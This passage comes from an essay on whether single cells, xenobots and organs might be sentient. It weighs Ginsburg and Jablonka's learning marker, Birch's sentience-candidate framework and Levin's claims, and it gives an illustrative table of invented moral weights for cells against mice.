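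Their marker has five parts, and the single-cell experiments come close to only some of them.

| What the organism must be able to do | Nearest result in a single cell |
|---|---|
| Learn about a combination of features | None; the signals were simple |
| Learn about a signal that meant nothing to it before | *Paramecium* came to react to a vibration it had almost always ignored |
| Use one learned signal to learn about another | None |
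| Link two events separated by a gap | *Stentor* reacted more to a weak tap one second before a strong one, but sensitisation may explain it |
| Revise a signal's value quickly when things change | *Paramecium* stopped reacting after the shocks stopped |

Honey bees and fruit flies have shown most of these abilities, though in separate experiments. Ginsburg and Jablonka suspect that sea slugs and nematodes lack the full set, although both can form simple associations.

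A cell's failure to meet the marker doesn't show that it feels nothing. Birch and colleagues say that the marker can identify conscious animals but not unconscious ones. Newborn babies would fail it, yet Jablonka and Ginsburg regard them as conscious because they are born with the brain organisation that evolved for this kind of learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg's claim that no organism felt anything before such learning evolved relies on their theory of that organisation, because the learning tests alone don't support it.

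### Evidence good enough to act on

Birch thinks people should make decisions without waiting for a theory of consciousness. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he proposes replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" His 2024 book sets two conditions for a candidate. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of feeling that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for them to identify risks to the creature's welfare and design precautions. According to a blogger's summary, SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), he makes snails and slugs an investigation priority but places plants and single-celled organisms in neither category, because he finds no credible evidence that they feel anything.

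Birch (2023) doesn't accept flexible growth as evidence of feeling either. In *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity*, he notes that biologists don't treat the "decisions" of a developing animal as signs of feeling, since sentience is a product of development and doesn't guide it. He wants the same standard for plants. It would also apply to Levin's tadpole faces and flatworm trunks, however well they correct their shape.

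Lakhany argues that Birch can't stay neutral about which living things are conscious. Birch accepts that reasonable people may believe all of them are, but his demand for evidence excludes cells. People who hold that belief think being alive is evidence enough. If Birch dropped the demand, every living thing would become a candidate and the framework would no longer guide anyone. Lakhany is right that a standard of evidence favours some views over others. The objection is weaker against Birch's second condition, because even someone convinced that cells are conscious has to know what harms a cell before taking precautions on its behalf.

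### Levin on livers and biobots

Levin says he is not a consciousness researcher. In *My talk on consciousness at the Science of Consciousness 2023*, he offers no theory of his own, only reasons to suspect consciousness in other parts of the body and in unusual living things. His opinion, however, is that "consciousness goes all the way down". In his Platonic theory, consciousness is the view from the space of patterns into the physical world, so parents and engineers build bodies through which it can act rather than creating it.

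Levin says that people should take consciousness in organs seriously for the same reasons that they attribute it to one another. But people usually rely on what others say, on their similar brains and on their similar behaviour when hurt. A liver offers none of these. It is only competent at its work, and the knee jerk shows that competence isn't enough to establish consciousness. In *Brains and Where Else?*, a 2025 preprint, Levin and Rouleau find that most theories of consciousness contain little that singles out brains. That is a fair criticism of the theories, but it doesn't show that a liver satisfies them. For example, a popular theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processes. To apply that theory to the liver, someone would have to find such a broadcast there.

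The bioethics paper *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* notes that Levin's experiments are far from proving that cells are conscious, and that his group doesn't claim to have proved it.

His ethical argument is stronger. Rouleau and Levin observe that people could once judge how to treat a thing by tapping it. A metallic thud meant a machine that its owner could dismantle, and a warm, soft surface meant a creature that might need protection. Biobots, and hybrids of living tissue and electronics, make that test useless. They conclude that people should not base their treatment of a being on what it is made of or how it came to exist. Few would deny that pain in an engineered animal would matter as much as the same pain in an evolved one. But a laboratory can apply this principle to its biobots only once it has some reason to think that they feel.

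### What would anyone owe a dish of cells?

The views of Robinson and colleagues and of Feinberg both imply that nobody owes anything to a xenobot or its cells, though people may have duties to the animals or patients who supplied the cells. Birch's approach leads to the same treatment for now, but new evidence could change that. Biobots with neurons deserve the closest attention, and Birch already counts neural organoids, which are small lumps of lab-grown nerve tissue, among the difficult cases.

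If every cell feels, the number of cells could matter enormously. In the self-replication experiment, each dish held about 60,000 loose frog cells, and a litre of dense bacterial culture holds roughly a trillion cells. If harms to separate cells add up, how much a dish matters morally depends on the weight given to one cell's suffering relative to a mouse's. The weights below are invented.

| Weight of one cell, if a mouse counts as 1 | 60,000 frog cells | A trillion bacteria |
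|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 60 mice | A billion mice |
| One millionth | 0.06 of a mouse | A million mice |
| One billionth | 0.00006 of a mouse | A thousand mice |
| One trillionth | Almost nothing | One mouse |

The cellular theory doesn't settle whether pouring bleach into the culture is a trivial act or an atrocity. Giving the theory only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true would divide every figure by a thousand, but the ratio between the highest and lowest would stay the same. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* discusses the related worry that enough small minds might outweigh human beings. Some philosophers would refuse to add the harms at all, since they don't think any number of tiny pains can outweigh one terrible one, but they would still need to know whether a cell's pain is tiny.

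Levin says the right question about consciousness is "what kind and how much", but he has no measure of it. His cognitive light cone ranks agents by the size of their goals, but a newborn baby with hardly any goals beyond the present can be in great pain. Even the number of subjects is uncertain. He thinks a body contains many minds, so a ball of 50 cells might hold one, 50, 51 or, if molecules count, far more.

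It is also unclear what a cell would want. *E. coli* tumbles more when conditions get worse, but the circuit that controls tumbling soon returns to its usual activity, even if conditions stay poor. If tumbling were a sign of distress, a bacterium in steadily poor surroundings would be no more distressed than one in rich surroundings. A scientist who wanted to treat a culture well would not know whether to feed it, dilute it or leave it alone.

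The vertebrates in these experiments are easier to judge. The tadpoles whose faces researchers deformed have a much stronger claim to moral concern than any xenobot. Feinberg counts all vertebrates as conscious, as do Robinson and colleagues, and Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute open-ended learning to most of them. Flatworms are a harder case because they have brains but are on none of these lists.
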